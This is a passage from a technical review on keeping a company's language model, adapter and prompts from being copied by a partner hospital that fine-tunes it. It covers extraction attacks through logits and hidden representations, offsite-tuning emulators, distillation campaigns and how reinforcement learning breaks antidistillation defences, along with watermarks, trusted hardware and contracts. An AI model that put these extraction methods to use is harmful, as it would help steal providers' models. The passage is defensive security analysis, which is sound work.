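On SST-2, the hospital's own model gave a different answer from the company's model on about one sentence in 11, while the copy made from hidden representations did so on one in 125. Copying made a bigger difference on RTE, where the hospital's own model learned much less from 32 examples.

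Passive attacks on logits achieved little. On RTE they produced copies that agreed with the company's adapter less often than the hospital's own model did. Adding public sentences made logits much more useful to the attacker, which suggests that the passive attacker mainly lacked queries. The altered SecP-Tuning leaked least, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its logits coming from trial versions of the adapter instead of the current one.

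The copies were also more accurate than the models the hospital could train alone. On RTE, the company's adapter was right 76.8% of the time, the copy made from hidden representations 74.8%, and the hospital's own model 65.1%. On SST-2, the figures were 90.4%, 90.6% and 86.4%.

Agreement rose by at most 2.5 percentage points when values came from the last 100 steps instead of one step. A company therefore can't protect its adapter by revealing values only occasionally. The noise in SAP doesn't protect the adapter either, because the hospital adds it and knows what it added.

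The SAP results depend on Xie and colleagues' assumption that the hospital receives hidden representations. Shen and colleagues write only that the company returns the model's output. *VFLAIR-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for split language models, lists SAP as a two-part split, in which the company runs everything after the cut. If the output is a set of logits, SAP should leak about as much as PrivTuner. The 99.2% figure applies more clearly to three-part splits like the one in *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Private Fine-Tuning in Split-Based Frameworks* (2024), where the client also runs the last layers and so has to receive hidden representations.

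### Secret bases, blank adapters and long letters

SAP, PrivTuner and SecP-Tuning were designed for a company with a secret base model, but Xie and colleagues gave their attacker the base model and the adapter's rank and position. A hospital without the base model can't test its guesses by running *g*. It would have to train a different model on the values it receives, as in Knockoff Nets, and the agreement figures in the table don't predict how well that would work.

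The company in the experiments had also put a lot of work into its adapter before the hospital contributed anything. As with Wen and colleagues' attacks, the hospital would gain little by copying an adapter trained only on the hospital's own examples. Xie and colleagues' security model also covers blank adapters, but their attack experiments used only adapters that the company had already trained.

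They did not test a large generative model. Full logits for a 300-token letter, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, would be 30 million numbers, compared with two for a film review. During ordinary training, the company's model and the copy would also predict each token of the same correct letter, so their scores would stay comparable. Yao and colleagues found that scores from finished services became hard to compare once the two models had written different words. Both points favour the attacker, but a larger model usually has a larger adapter, which would take more computing to fit.

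### Training entirely on shares

One response is to improve split learning. *PISA*, a split design presented in 2026, is intended to protect both the data and the model. *PISA* reports a 23.0% gain in the adapted model's performance over a method that puts data privacy first, but this figure does not measure how hard the model is to copy.

Xie and colleagues instead designed VeilTune, which reveals nothing about the adapter to the hospital during training. The hospital runs its letters through the first 16 blocks of the public base, which contain no adapter, and divides the results and its labels into shares. The company does the same with its adapter. Together they calculate the predictions, loss, gradients and updates on the shares, and only the company receives the finished adapter. Xie and colleagues prove that someone who knew nothing about the adapter could generate everything the hospital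 sees, using random numbers, so the hospital gets no answers that it could use to train a copy.

Rounding was one of the main difficulties. The shares represent numbers with a fixed number of binary places, and multiplying two numbers doubles the places. Each party then shortens its own share, which needs no communication but occasionally makes the result wrong by about 2<sup>32</sup>, or four billion. A training step does this millions of times, so some steps contain such an error.

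VeilTune checks whether any entry in the gradient is larger than 10 in size. It stores the result as a secret bit *o*, which is 1 for a good step and 0 for a corrupted one, and updates each stored value *ω* by

*ω* ← *ω* + *o*(*ω′* − *ω*)

where *ω′* is the proposed new value. If *o* is 0, nothing changes, and neither party learns that the protocol skipped the step. In one run on RTE, accuracy was 65.7% with skipping but 52.7%, close to chance, without it.

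The table shows the resources used to train with 16 examples per class on a fast local network. Training took 100 steps for RTE and 150 for each of the other tasks.

| Task | Average tokens per input | Time | Communication per party | Steps skipped | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, VeilTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | 2.5 hours | 3.9 TB | About 10% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| AG News | 56 | 6.1 hours | 10.7 TB | About 40% | 87.6% | 87.0% |
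| RTE | 68 | 6.5 hours | 11.4 TB | About 40% | 66.5% | 65.0% |
| Yelp | 100 | 11.8 hours | 20.5 TB | About 50% | 92.0% | 90.3% |

These figures don't include the random numbers that the parties need before training starts, which add about another terabyte for SST-2. Over a slower connection of 200 megabits per second, SST-2 took 27.7 hours and Yelp took 126 hours.

Luo and colleagues reported 8.8 hours and 14.2 terabytes for SecP-Tuning on SST-2, and 65.9 hours and 67.4 terabytes for full fine-tuning on shares. VeilTune needs less partly because it doesn't process padding, the filler that makes all inputs in a batch the same length. If it did, one step on SST-2 would need nearly twice as much communication.

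VeilTune was also more accurate than SecP-Tuning on average (82.2% compared with 76.9%), though SecP-Tuning did better on SST-2. Most of the difference probably comes from training an adapter instead of a soft prompt. When Xie and colleagues used SecP-Tuning's search method to train a LoRA adapter without protection, it averaged 81.7%.

Even if communication grew only in proportion to length, a batch of 32 hospital notes of 1,000 tokens each would need about 1.4 terabytes per step. The share of skipped steps in the table also rises with length, roughly as it would if errors were independent. At that rate, only about one step in a thousand would be usable with 1,000-token notes. More exact rounding methods would avoid the errors but require more communication.

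The protection depends on a dealer, a third party that supplies the random numbers used in multiplication and must not collude with the hospital or the company. It also assumes that both parties follow the protocol, so the proof doesn't cover a hospital that sends false values during the calculation. The company learns the length of each input unless the hospital pads its letters, which takes extra computation, and might infer something about the letters from the finished adapter. A company with a secret base model couldn't use VeilTune as it stands, because the hospital runs the lower blocks itself and the method relies on public weights to limit the computation needed for matrix multiplication.

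VeilTune protects the adapter only during training. Once the hospital starts using the finished service, it can collect answers and train a copy on them. But by then the company can return labels without scores, because the hospital no longer needs the scores to calculate a loss.

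## Sending the domain party a compressed model

Offsite-tuning takes much less computation and communication than training on secret shares, because the hospital trains alone on a compressed version of the company's model and each party sends the other a single file. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) introduced the method for models whose owners won't share the weights. One use the paper suggests is adapting a model to patient records that a hospital can't send out.

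### How offsite-tuning works

The company splits its model into a few layers at the start, a few at the end and a long middle section. For language models, Xiao and colleagues took two layers at each end. The hospital will train these four layers. Xiao and colleagues call them the adapter, though they are part of the company's own model and not extra parameters like a LoRA adapter.

The company then compresses the middle. Xiao and colleagues got the best results by dropping layers at regular intervals. From OPT-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers, they kept 8 of the 20 middle layers. They then trained the remaining layers to imitate the full middle section, by minimising

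(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> ‖*Ê*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) − *E*(*x*<sub>i</sub>)‖²

where *E* is the original middle, *Ê* the shortened one, and *x*<sub>i</sub> the values that the first two layers pass on. This is a form of distillation.

The shortened middle and the four outer layers together make a complete small model, the emulator. The hospital freezes the middle, trains the outer layers on its letters and sends the trained layers back. The company puts them into the full model in place of the originals. Training adjusts the first layers using a gradient that passes back through the middle, so the shortened middle has to behave enough like the original for that gradient to point in roughly the right direction.

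The hospital also needs less hardware. On GPT-2 XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, offsite-tuning combined with LoRA ran 6.5 times faster than full fine-tuning and used 5.6 times less memory. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that an emulator with a third of the middle layers would still be huge for a model like GPT-3. A third of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters is nearly 60 billion.

### The performance-gap test

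Xiao and colleagues require the plugged-in model to perform better than the untuned full model, which shows that the training helped. To protect the company, it must also perform better than the tuned emulator. Otherwise, the hospital could keep using the emulator and stop paying the company.

The table gives accuracy for OPT-1.3B. The last two columns are differences between the others.

| Test | Untuned full model | Tuned emulator | Plugged-in model | Gain over untuned model | Lead over emulator |
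|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA: elementary science | 23.4% | 24.8% | 29.0% | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| PIQA: everyday physics | 71.6% | 71.6% | 74.5% | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| ARC-Easy: school science | 56.9% | 58.1% | 59.4% | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge: harder school science | 23.5% | 26.1% | 27.8% | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a text continues | 41.5% | 37.0% | 43.3% | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| SciQ: science exams | 84.4% | 92.2% | 92.9% | 8.5 | 0.7 |
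| WebQuestions: factual questions | 4.6% | 24.3% | 26.2% | 21.6 | 1.9 |
| RACE: reading comprehension | 34.2% | 38.6% | 38.9% | 4.7 | 0.3 |
| Average | 42.5% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 6.5 | 2.4 |

OPT-1.3B passes on all eight tests, but its lead over the emulator is less than one point on SciQ and RACE. The tuned emulator beats the untuned full model on six tests and ties on one. On average, it scores 4.1 points higher than the untuned model, compared with 6.5 points higher for the plugged-in model. A hospital that never returned the trained layers would therefore keep 63% of the improvement.

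The lead was much larger when the compression was cruder. Xiao and colleagues didn't have the resources to distil the emulator for OPT-6.7B, so they compressed it only by dropping layers. By my calculation from their scores, the tuned emulator averaged 35.6%, compared with about 48% for the untuned full model and 53.0% for the plugged-in one.

Distilling the emulator improves the company's plugged-in model but narrows its lead over the emulator. With GPT-2 XL, distillation lowered the plugged-in model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 19.69 to 14.94, but its lead shrank from 10.79 to 2.70. The lead is also smaller on easy tasks. For two vision models, the tuned emulator came within one percentage point of the plugged-in version on each of six image-classification tasks. Xiao and colleagues suggest that small models already do such tasks well. The lead might also be small for a hospital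 that only needs to sort letters between two codes.

### Choosing what to compress

*ScaleOT* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2024) searches for the layers a model can best do without, instead of dropping layers at regular intervals. It trains a small substitute network for each layer, then repeatedly swaps half the layers for their substitutes. When a combination predicts text better than the average for that round, the layers it kept gain importance. The hospital trains the most important layers, and substitutes replace the least important quarter. In the remaining layers, the company reduces the rank of the attention matrices, because this lowers the emulator's performance more than the plugged-in model's.

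On GPT-2 XL, the tuned emulator averaged 48.5% and the plugged-in model 50.1% without the rank reduction, compared with 45.0% and 49.3% with it. The rank reduction widened the gap from 1.6 points to 4.3 but lowered the company's own performance by 0.8 points.

ScaleOT has to train its substitute networks. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, looked for a method that needs no training at all. They treat compression as adding an error *δ* to the weights, and choose the compression with the lowest score:

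‖*Hδ*‖<sub>1</sub> − *λ*(*g*·*δ*)

Here *g* measures how the model's loss changes with each weight, and *H* measures how *g* changes. The first term estimates how far the compression would shift the gradients, and the second estimates how much it would raise the emulator's loss. A low score means the emulator gets worse at the task but still trains the outer layers in the right direction. *λ* sets the balance between these two aims.

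The GradOT paper compares five methods on OPT-1.3B, using the same eight tests. One of them, CRaSh, reuses the remaining layers in place of the dropped ones. Ordinary fine-tuning of the full model averaged 49.9%.

| Method | Emulator before tuning | Emulator after tuning | Plugged-in model | Gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning, distilled | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.0% | 2.4 |
| Offsite-tuning, not distilled | 28.2% | 43.2% | 46.5% | 3.3 |
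| CRaSh | 34.3% | 43.6% | 48.4% | 4.8 |
| ScaleOT | 32.6% | 46.2% | 49.9% | 3.7 |
| GradOT | 27.3% | 45.0% | 49.8% | 4.8 |

GradOT loses almost no performance and ties for the widest gap. The paper also cites its emulator's low score before tuning as evidence of better protection, but that score matters little when the hospital has the data to tune the emulator. Tuning raised the score from 27.3% to 45.0%, and every tuned emulator in the table beats the untuned full model's 42.5%. The paper says that all the methods pass the protection test, yet on WebQuestions the undistilled emulator scored 21.8%, higher than its plugged-in model's 21.4%.

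### Why a gap doesn't prove the model is safe

The performance gap measures how useful the emulator is, not how much of the company's model it contains. The emulator's outer layers are exact copies of the company's. To run the emulator, the hospital also needs the output projection, the layer that Carlini and colleagues had to extract from OpenAI's models through queries.

Middle layers that the company keeps but does not distill are also exact copies. OPT-6.7B had a gap of 17 points, the most reassuring result so far, but its emulator contained 22 of the model's 32 layers unchanged. Distillation would have altered 18 of those, the middle layers, but it also tends to narrow the gap, so improving one kind of protection can weaken the other.

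With ScaleOT, the model owner hands over exact copies of the layers that the method's search ranked most important. The method compresses only the attention matrices in the other original layers and leaves the rest of their weights unchanged. For GPT-2 XL, the hospital would hold a model with 1.05 billion parameters, compared with 1.64 billion in the original.

The hospital can also train the middle instead of leaving it frozen. In *FedProxy*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which several clients train every layer of a pruned model made from the more influential half of the company's layers. The company merges the clients' results and uses them to overwrite the matching layers in its full model. The table shows average accuracy for LLaMA2-7B.

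| Model | Four language-understanding tasks | Four question-answering tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, untuned | 54.9% | 46.0% |
| Pruned model, untuned | 52.1% | 22.4% |
| Pruned model, tuned | 86.0% | 42.6% |
| Full model with tuned layers plugged in | 80.4% | 59.4% |

The clients ended up with a better model than the company on the language-understanding tasks, which involve choosing among a few labels, as in assigning a diagnosis code from a short list. The company kept a clear lead on question answering. Fan and colleagues argue that the pruned model poses little risk because it is weak before tuning, but the clients have already tuned it. They acknowledge that their design offers no formal guarantee.

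A hospital that wanted the full model could try to replace the missing layers with new ones and train them on answers from the finished service. Having some of the original layers can help a lot, as it did in Li, Rakin and colleagues' split-learning attack on an image classifier.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published attack that rebuilds a full language model from an offsite-tuning emulator, though Xiao and colleagues left the possibility open in 2023. The lack of an attack is weak evidence of safety, because the papers on ScaleOT, GradOT and FedProxy measure performance and don't report trying to rebuild the missing layers. *LoREnc* (2026), which protects models on users' devices by encrypting part of their weights, sets a harder standard by assuming that an attacker will try to restore the weights by limited fine-tuning or by methods such as the one Horwitz and colleagues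 used on merged models.

*Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more direct test, though for image and audio classifiers. The customer runs a public part of the model, and the owner keeps a private part encrypted. The test is whether having the public part makes an extraction attack more successful than using ordinary queries alone. A company could do the same by attacking its own service with and without the emulator.

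Even a perfect emulator wouldn't keep the trained layers secret from the hospital, since the hospital trains them. The hospital can keep a copy of the layers, and an intruder on its systems could take both the layers and the emulator.

### Designs that send less

Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Prada*, object that offsite-tuning reveals the model's structure and some of its weights. With Prada, the hospital downloads a small public model that uses the same list of tokens as the company's model, and fine-tunes it with LoRA. To write a letter, it runs the small model with and without the LoRA adapter and adds the difference to the company's logits:

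*z* = *z*<sub>company</sub> + (*z*<sub>tuned</sub> − *z*<sub>untuned</sub>)

Suppose the company's model gives amoxicillin, doxycycline and azithromycin logits of 2, 1 and 0. If tuning raises the small model's logit for doxycycline from 1 to 3 and leaves the other two unchanged, the adjusted logits are 2, 3 and 0, and doxycycline becomes the most likely choice.

With LLaMA2-13B as the company's model and LLaMA2-7B as the small model, Prada scored 68.0% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, compared with 60.2% for offsite-tuning. On school mathematics, Prada scored 20.6% and offsite-tuning 21.3%. Prada is slow because the two sides exchange data while generating text. In one test with a Qwen model, each token took 206 milliseconds instead of 58, or 131 when the company sent several tokens at a time.

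Wang and colleagues give Prada the highest rating for model privacy, which is too generous. The hospital receives a logit for every token on the list at every position, and these are the inputs required for Carlini and colleagues' attack on the last layer. For a model of width 4,096, fourteen letters of 300 tokens each would supply enough logit vectors.

In an earlier design, Kim, Kim and Bak's *PEMA* (2023), the company sends the hospital the model's last layer, called the output projection, and the final hidden representation for each token. The hospital trains small matrices that turn these representations into predictions suited to its task, then blends them with the company's predictions. When translating English into German with OPT-1.3B, PEMA scored 12.87 on a measure of overlap with reference translations, compared with 7.65 for offsite-tuning, and needed less than a tenth of the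 memory for training. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the output projection is a problem for model privacy.

*Model-based Large Language Model Customization as Service* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents Llamdex, a system that reverses the direction. The hospital trains a small model on its records and uploads it to the company. The company connects it to the large model through extra modules, which it trains without the hospital's data. The hospital can add noise under differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one patient's record can affect the result. At the same level of privacy, Llamdex was up to 26% more accurate than methods that use artificial records protected by noise.

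The company can also send artificial text to the hospital. The company's model can write sample letters, and the hospital can train its own small model on them. The company reveals only text, but someone trying to copy its model would want that same text. Liu and colleagues warn that such samples are often low quality and may not resemble the private data.

| Design | What the hospital receives | What the company receives |
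|---|---|---|
| Offsite-tuning | Exact outer layers, output projection, compressed middle | Trained outer layers, then patient notes once the service is running |
| FedProxy | About half the model's layers | Trained changes to those layers, then patient notes |
| PEMA | Output projection, hidden representations, probabilities | Patient notes during training and use |
| Prada | Logits for every token | Patient notes and the corrected text during use |
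| Llamdex | Answers | A small model trained on patient records, then queries |
| Artificial records from the hospital | Answers | The artificial records, then patient notes |
| Sample letters from the company | Text | A description of the task |

### Moving the exposure

One objection to all these designs is that they shift exposure instead of ending it, and the table largely supports this. Liu and colleagues recommend collaborative methods, but these include offsite-tuning, which gives weights away. They also note that designs like Prada expose private data to the large model during use. CoGenesis, which they cite, sends the large model only instructions that contain nothing sensitive, but that would be hard to do for a discharge letter, which is mostly sensitive details.

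Returning trained layers exposes the hospital as well. The company can subtract the original layers to see what the training changed. After a single step of plain gradient descent, that difference is the gradient multiplied by a constant, and *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) presents an attack that rebuilds clients' text from gradients. Offsite-tuning returns the layers only after many steps, so the attack doesn't directly apply. Xiao and colleagues leave open whether someone could recover the training data from the finished layers.

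Moving the exposure can still be worthwhile if the company then sends answers, which it can stop providing, instead of an emulator. With Llamdex, the hospital sees no more of the company's model than it would through an ordinary hosted service, and it uploads a small model instead of its letters.

The two parties' interests conflict most once the adapted model is in use. If the full model runs on the company's servers, the hospital has to send it patient notes, and Xiao and colleagues leave that problem to other methods, such as encryption. A hospital that can't send notes out would have to rely on a model it can run itself, such as the tuned emulator. But the company does better on the protection test when the emulator performs worse.

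## Protections that apply to every route

Most of the protections described so far guard one asset on one route. Removing the logit-bias option makes the last layer much harder to recover, filters stop some models from repeating their prompts, training on secret shares hides the adapter until training ends, and using an emulator lets the owner withhold part of the model. These protections do little to stop a hospital from collecting the finished service's answers and training a copy on them.

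More broadly, a company can share less with the other party, watch for copying, make its model's answers less useful for training other models, trace copies afterwards, keep the model inside protected hardware, or rely on contracts and the courts.

### Sending less

Withholding scores is easy and blocks attacks that recover a private last layer by solving equations. It also makes small linear models much harder to copy, but it barely hindered Krishna and colleagues' copies of BERT models. The hospital's staff would also lose the scores they use to decide which diagnosis codes to double-check. As a compromise, the company could attach a simple warning to uncertain codes, which would give a copier far less information than 20 scores would.

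Rounding probabilities to two decimals changes little when there are only two possible codes, but when there are thousands, most of the probabilities become zero. At most 200 codes can have a probability of 0.005 or more, and everything below that rounds to zero, which has no logarithm to put into an equation. For a patient whose case is clear-cut, only two or three codes might reach 0.005.

Query limits protect against attacks that need a very large number of queries. Suppose the hospital needs 100 letters a day and the company allows it 150 queries. Recovering the last layer of OpenAI's ada required up to 20 million queries, which would take 365 years at that rate.

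Copying a narrow task takes far fewer queries, and the hospital's ordinary letters may be enough. In 200 days, the 50 spare queries a day would also add up to 10,000, the budget Wang and colleagues allowed for copying an image adapter. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also stop the hospital from writing its letters. Zhao and colleagues warn that as attacks become more efficient, a copier may finish before the provider's defences respond.

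### Watching for copying

A provider can also look for suspicious patterns among the queries it accepts. Anthropic has built tools that look for coordination between accounts and classifiers that look for attempts to draw out written reasoning. In the campaign it attributed to DeepSeek, accounts sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods. In Anthropic's example, one prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts look suspicious.

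The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing each customer's usage with its subscription and checking new accounts that immediately use as much as they can. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to pool their records, because a campaign spread over several companies may look ordinary to each one.

An honest hospital could set off many of the same alarms.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation at a hospital |
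|---|---|
| Many queries on one narrow subject | The hospital bought the model for discharge letters |
| Nearly identical prompts | Its software uses one template for every patient |
| A new account at full usage | It is assigning codes to several years of old records |
| Requests for written reasoning | Auditors want to know why a code applies |
| The same pattern from several accounts | Each ward has its own account |

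The company knows who the hospital is and can ask how many patients it treats, so a jump in queries without a jump in admissions would stand out. This could expose an intruder who uses the hospital's key to send thousands of invented notes, or the active attacker in Xie and colleagues' study, who adds public sentences to each training batch. It wouldn't expose a hospital that trains a copy of the model on letters it needed anyway, because its queries would look the same as before.

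Monitoring also conflicts with privacy. The company has to read the notes to recognise invented ones, and it can't do that in designs that encrypt the hospital's letters or split them into random shares.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most encouraging figure from a live service. In October, the company said early evidence suggested that its new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. This is the company's own estimate, and it probably doesn't include campaigns that Anthropic has never noticed.

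A cut of that size would reduce the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February to between 160,000 and 1.6 million, which is still far more than an attacker may need to copy one narrow task.

In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a similar combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI separates protecting individual requests and responses from investigating coordinated campaigns. If a single hospital copied a model from its own account, the protections on individual requests and responses would have to detect it, because there would be no coordinated campaign to investigate.

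### Spoiling the answers as training material

A company can alter its model's answers so that they stay useful to readers but work poorly as training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this by changing how the model picks each token.

The company doesn't know what model a thief will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. It first works out the direction *g* in which a change to the proxy's weights *θ* would raise its error on a chosen task most steeply. It then stores a second version of the proxy, moved a tiny step *ε* in that direction. For every possible next token *x*, it compares the probabilities *q* that the two versions give:

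Δ(*x*) = [log *q*(*x*; *θ* + *εg*) − log *q*(*x*; *θ*)] / *ε*

A positive Δ means that the slightly worse proxy finds the token more likely. Training on a token makes that token more likely, so training on this one should push a copy towards the worse version. The company therefore favours such tokens when it writes its answer, choosing each with a probability proportional to

exp(log *p*(*x*)/*τ* + *λ*Δ(*x*))

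where *p* is the original model's probability, *τ* is the usual setting for how random the output is, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection.

In the antibiotic example, the company's model gives amoxicillin, doxycycline and azithromycin probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Suppose *τ* is 1 and *λ*Δ is 1 for doxycycline and 0 for the others. The probability of doxycycline then almost doubles to 0.47, level with amoxicillin, although nothing about the patient has changed.

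Savani and colleagues intended the method for long written reasoning, where a model can often word a step in several ways and still reach the right answer. They protected a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model, used a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as the proxy, and trained copies from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems.

With the protection on, the original could still get 70% of answers right, while copies trained on its text became worse than they had been before training. Making the output more random had the same effect on copies only when the original's accuracy fell to 20%. The method also worked when the proxy and the copy had different architectures, which matters because the company can't choose the thief's model.

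The proxy has to run twice for every token. If computation grows in proportion to model size, this adds about 86% to the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter model, but only about 3% for a 175-billion-parameter model.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) reports that the altered text often contains recurring noisy fragments. A reader might ignore these in a page of working, but the hospital couldn't send them to a patient. A careful copier can also take them as a sign that something is wrong. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect to spot countermeasures.

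*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) addresses the problem of detectability. It describes protection as a search through a permitted set of altered answers for those that would harm a copy most. Antidistillation sampling and Defensive Output Generation both fit this description. Savani and colleagues' version is greedy, meaning that it treats each answer separately instead of planning a whole set together.

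### What further training does to the protection

Most tests of these defences stop once the copy has learned from the original's answers, a step called distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that a serious copier would continue with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens the attempts that reach a correct answer. On mathematics problems, they found that distillation followed by reinforcement learning produced better models than either method alone.

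They then tested antidistillation sampling at three strengths, using a copy with half a billion parameters and an original three times as large.

| Protection | Original's relative loss of performance | Copy after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as a copy of the unprotected model |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as a copy of the unprotected model |
| High | 86% | Still clearly worse |

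All three settings had looked effective before the further training. At the low and mild settings, the copies also ended up better than a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, so the spoiled answers had still helped the copier. Javaheri and colleagues attribute the lasting damage at the highest setting to the original model having become a very bad teacher.

They consider even a 10% loss too much for a commercial service. If the hospital's model assigned the right code to 900 of every 1,000 letters, a 10% loss would leave 810 correct codes and add 90 wrong ones.

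The models were small, and mathematics suits reinforcement learning because a program can check the answer. The hospital could check codes the same way, since it has the correct codes for past patients. Letters would be harder to check, because no simple program can tell whether a discharge letter is good. Antidistillation might therefore work better for letters than for codes, but strange wording could also do the most harm in letters.

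Commercial providers more often protect reasoning by showing only a summary of it. Javaheri and colleagues tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. They found that a copy made from the summaries and final answers improved, after reinforcement learning, about as much as one made from the full reasoning would have. They disclosed the results to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publication. They expect any defence to fail if it reveals enough to reconstruct the approximate reasoning, and suggest examining requests in batches instead of one at a time.

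The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more selective approach, in which providers subtly alter responses only for suspected distillers. This spares most customers but relies on accurate monitoring. If the company mistook an honest hospital for a distiller, it would secretly give the hospital worse answers about real patients. For a medical service, suspending the account and asking questions would be safer.

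### Marking answers to trace a copy

A watermark puts a hidden statistical pattern into the company's answers in the hope that a model trained on them will reproduce the pattern, but it doesn't prevent copying.

*δ-Steal* (Dang, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes how an owner would test a suspect model by sending it prompts, running a watermark detector on each reply, and comparing the results with a threshold. Some watermarks change the model's token scores. One well-known design divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and raises the scores of green tokens. Other watermarks leave the scores unchanged and alter how the service draws tokens from them, which has less effect on meaning.

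The arithmetic of the green list shows what such a test can achieve. Suppose half of all tokens would be green by chance, and a suspect's text has *n* tokens, of which *G* are green. The distance from chance, measured in standard deviations, is

*z* = (*G* − *n*/2) / (√*n*/2)

An owner who accuses every model with a *z* above 4 would wrongly accuse about 3 in 100,000 innocent models, if each token is an independent draw. The table shows how much text the owner would need to catch 98% of copies at that threshold.

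| Green tokens in the copy's text | Tokens needed | Letters of 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 900 | 3 |
| 55% | 3,600 | 12 |
| 52% | 22,500 | 75 |
| 51% | 90,000 | 300 |

Even a faint trace is enough if the owner can query the suspected copy often. But the company cannot query a copy that the hospital runs only on its own network.

Discharge letters often repeat text, which breaks the test's assumption that tokens are independent. Suppose every letter ends with the same 40-token paragraph of advice, and 26 of those tokens are green. One copy of the paragraph gives a *z* of 1.9, which is unremarkable. A hundred copies give 2,600 green tokens out of 4,000 and a *z* of 19, so the owner would accuse any hospital that used the same standard advice. A fair test has to count repeated passages only once.

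Watermarking also requires text whose wording can vary. The company can't swap one diagnosis code for another as a watermark, so a copy that only assigns codes would probably carry no watermark.

A positive result shows that someone trained the suspect model on marked text. It doesn't show who did so or whether they had permission. The hospital's letters go to patients and family doctors, and a model trained on a collection of those letters could pick up the mark even if its developer never used the company's service. A negative result proves even less, because watermark signals can be weakened, as Dang and colleagues, among others, have shown.

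### Fingerprints

A fingerprint uses features that a model already has, so the company doesn't have to alter any answers. It works best against someone who took the model's files. If the hospital trained its copy from a different public model, Finlayson and colleagues' logit test would identify that public model instead of the company's.

Testing for a stolen adapter is less certain. When set to catch 95% of true matches, Yao, Liang and colleagues' test also wrongly flagged 10% of non-matches. If the company tested 20 rival services and one had stolen its adapter, it should expect about one correct match and two false ones.

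Prompts are even harder to trace, because a watermark helps only if the thief reuses the original wording, and Yang, Li and colleagues' attack did not reuse it.

### Locking the model inside protected hardware

If patient records can't leave the hospital, the company can send its model to run inside a trusted execution environment on the hospital's machine. The model arrives encrypted. The processor then sends the company a signed record of the program it has loaded, a step called attestation. If the record matches the program the company approved, the company releases the key, and the processor decrypts the model inside protected memory that the hospital's administrators can't read.

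This can protect the base weights, the adapter and the system prompt together. The approved program could also count queries and stop at a limit, which would restore some of the control the company loses when a model leaves its servers. But the hospital still receives the model's answers, so it can train a copy on them, as it could with a hosted service.

The main worry is that someone will break the isolation. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 peer-reviewed works from 2019 to 2025 on models running on users' own devices. It concludes that isolation makes attacks harder, but that many studies have found ways around it. About half of the defences reviewed address intellectual property theft, compared with about a quarter of the attack papers, so some of those defences may look strong mainly because few people have tried to break them.

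The hospital is also in a better position than most attackers because it owns the machine. It can open the case, connect equipment and take as long as it likes. If someone publishes a new flaw, the company can withhold keys from unpatched machines, but it can't recover weights already extracted.

Trusted hardware is much faster than calculating on encrypted letters, because the processor works on ordinary numbers inside the protected area. PrivTuner's encryption made a prediction take about 2,400 times as long. Part of the cost of trusted hardware is equipment, since the hospital may need newer processors to protect the whole model and avoid the weaknesses of scrambled weights.

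### Contracts

Providers' terms of use can forbid conduct that technical measures can't prevent. Anthropic said the campaigns it uncovered violated its terms of service and regional restrictions, and the NSA, CISA and FBI also describe breaches of American companies' terms. But those terms did little to deter customers in another country who had allegedly opened thousands of fraudulent accounts.

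A hospital is much easier to hold to a contract, because the company knows the hospital's name and address and the hospital has money and a reputation to lose. The contract can also forbid conduct that the technical rules of joint training allow. Xie and colleagues' attacker follows all of those rules, but a clause against using the revealed values to train another model would make the same conduct a breach.

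A contractual ban on "competing" models may not cover a hospital that builds a copy for its own wards and never sells it. A duty to delete the company's answers would conflict with the hospital's duty to keep medical records, because the discharge letters the model writes are medical records. The hospital would then lawfully hold the best training set for a copy, so the contract would have to restrict how the hospital uses the letters instead of requiring their deletion.

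The company also has to discover the breach, and the limits of watermarks and monitoring described earlier apply here too. Without a right to inspect the hospital's systems, it might never find out. The contract does not bind an intruder, but it can require the hospital to secure its access keys and report a break-in quickly.

### Trade secrets and copyright

Trade-secret law can apply to people who never signed a contract. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Base weights and adapters on a guarded server fit this description well, but a system prompt that any user can get by asking the model fits it poorly.

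Trade-secret law is hardest to apply when someone copies a model's behaviour, because the Act covers secrets obtained by improper means, such as theft, misrepresentation or breach of a duty of secrecy, but excludes reverse engineering. Opening accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. When a hospital studies the answers to its own queries, that is closer to reverse engineering, unless it promised not to. The contract therefore affects the trade-secret claim too. Access controls, monitoring and similar measures can help show that the company took reasonable steps to protect its secrets, even if they failed to stop the copying.

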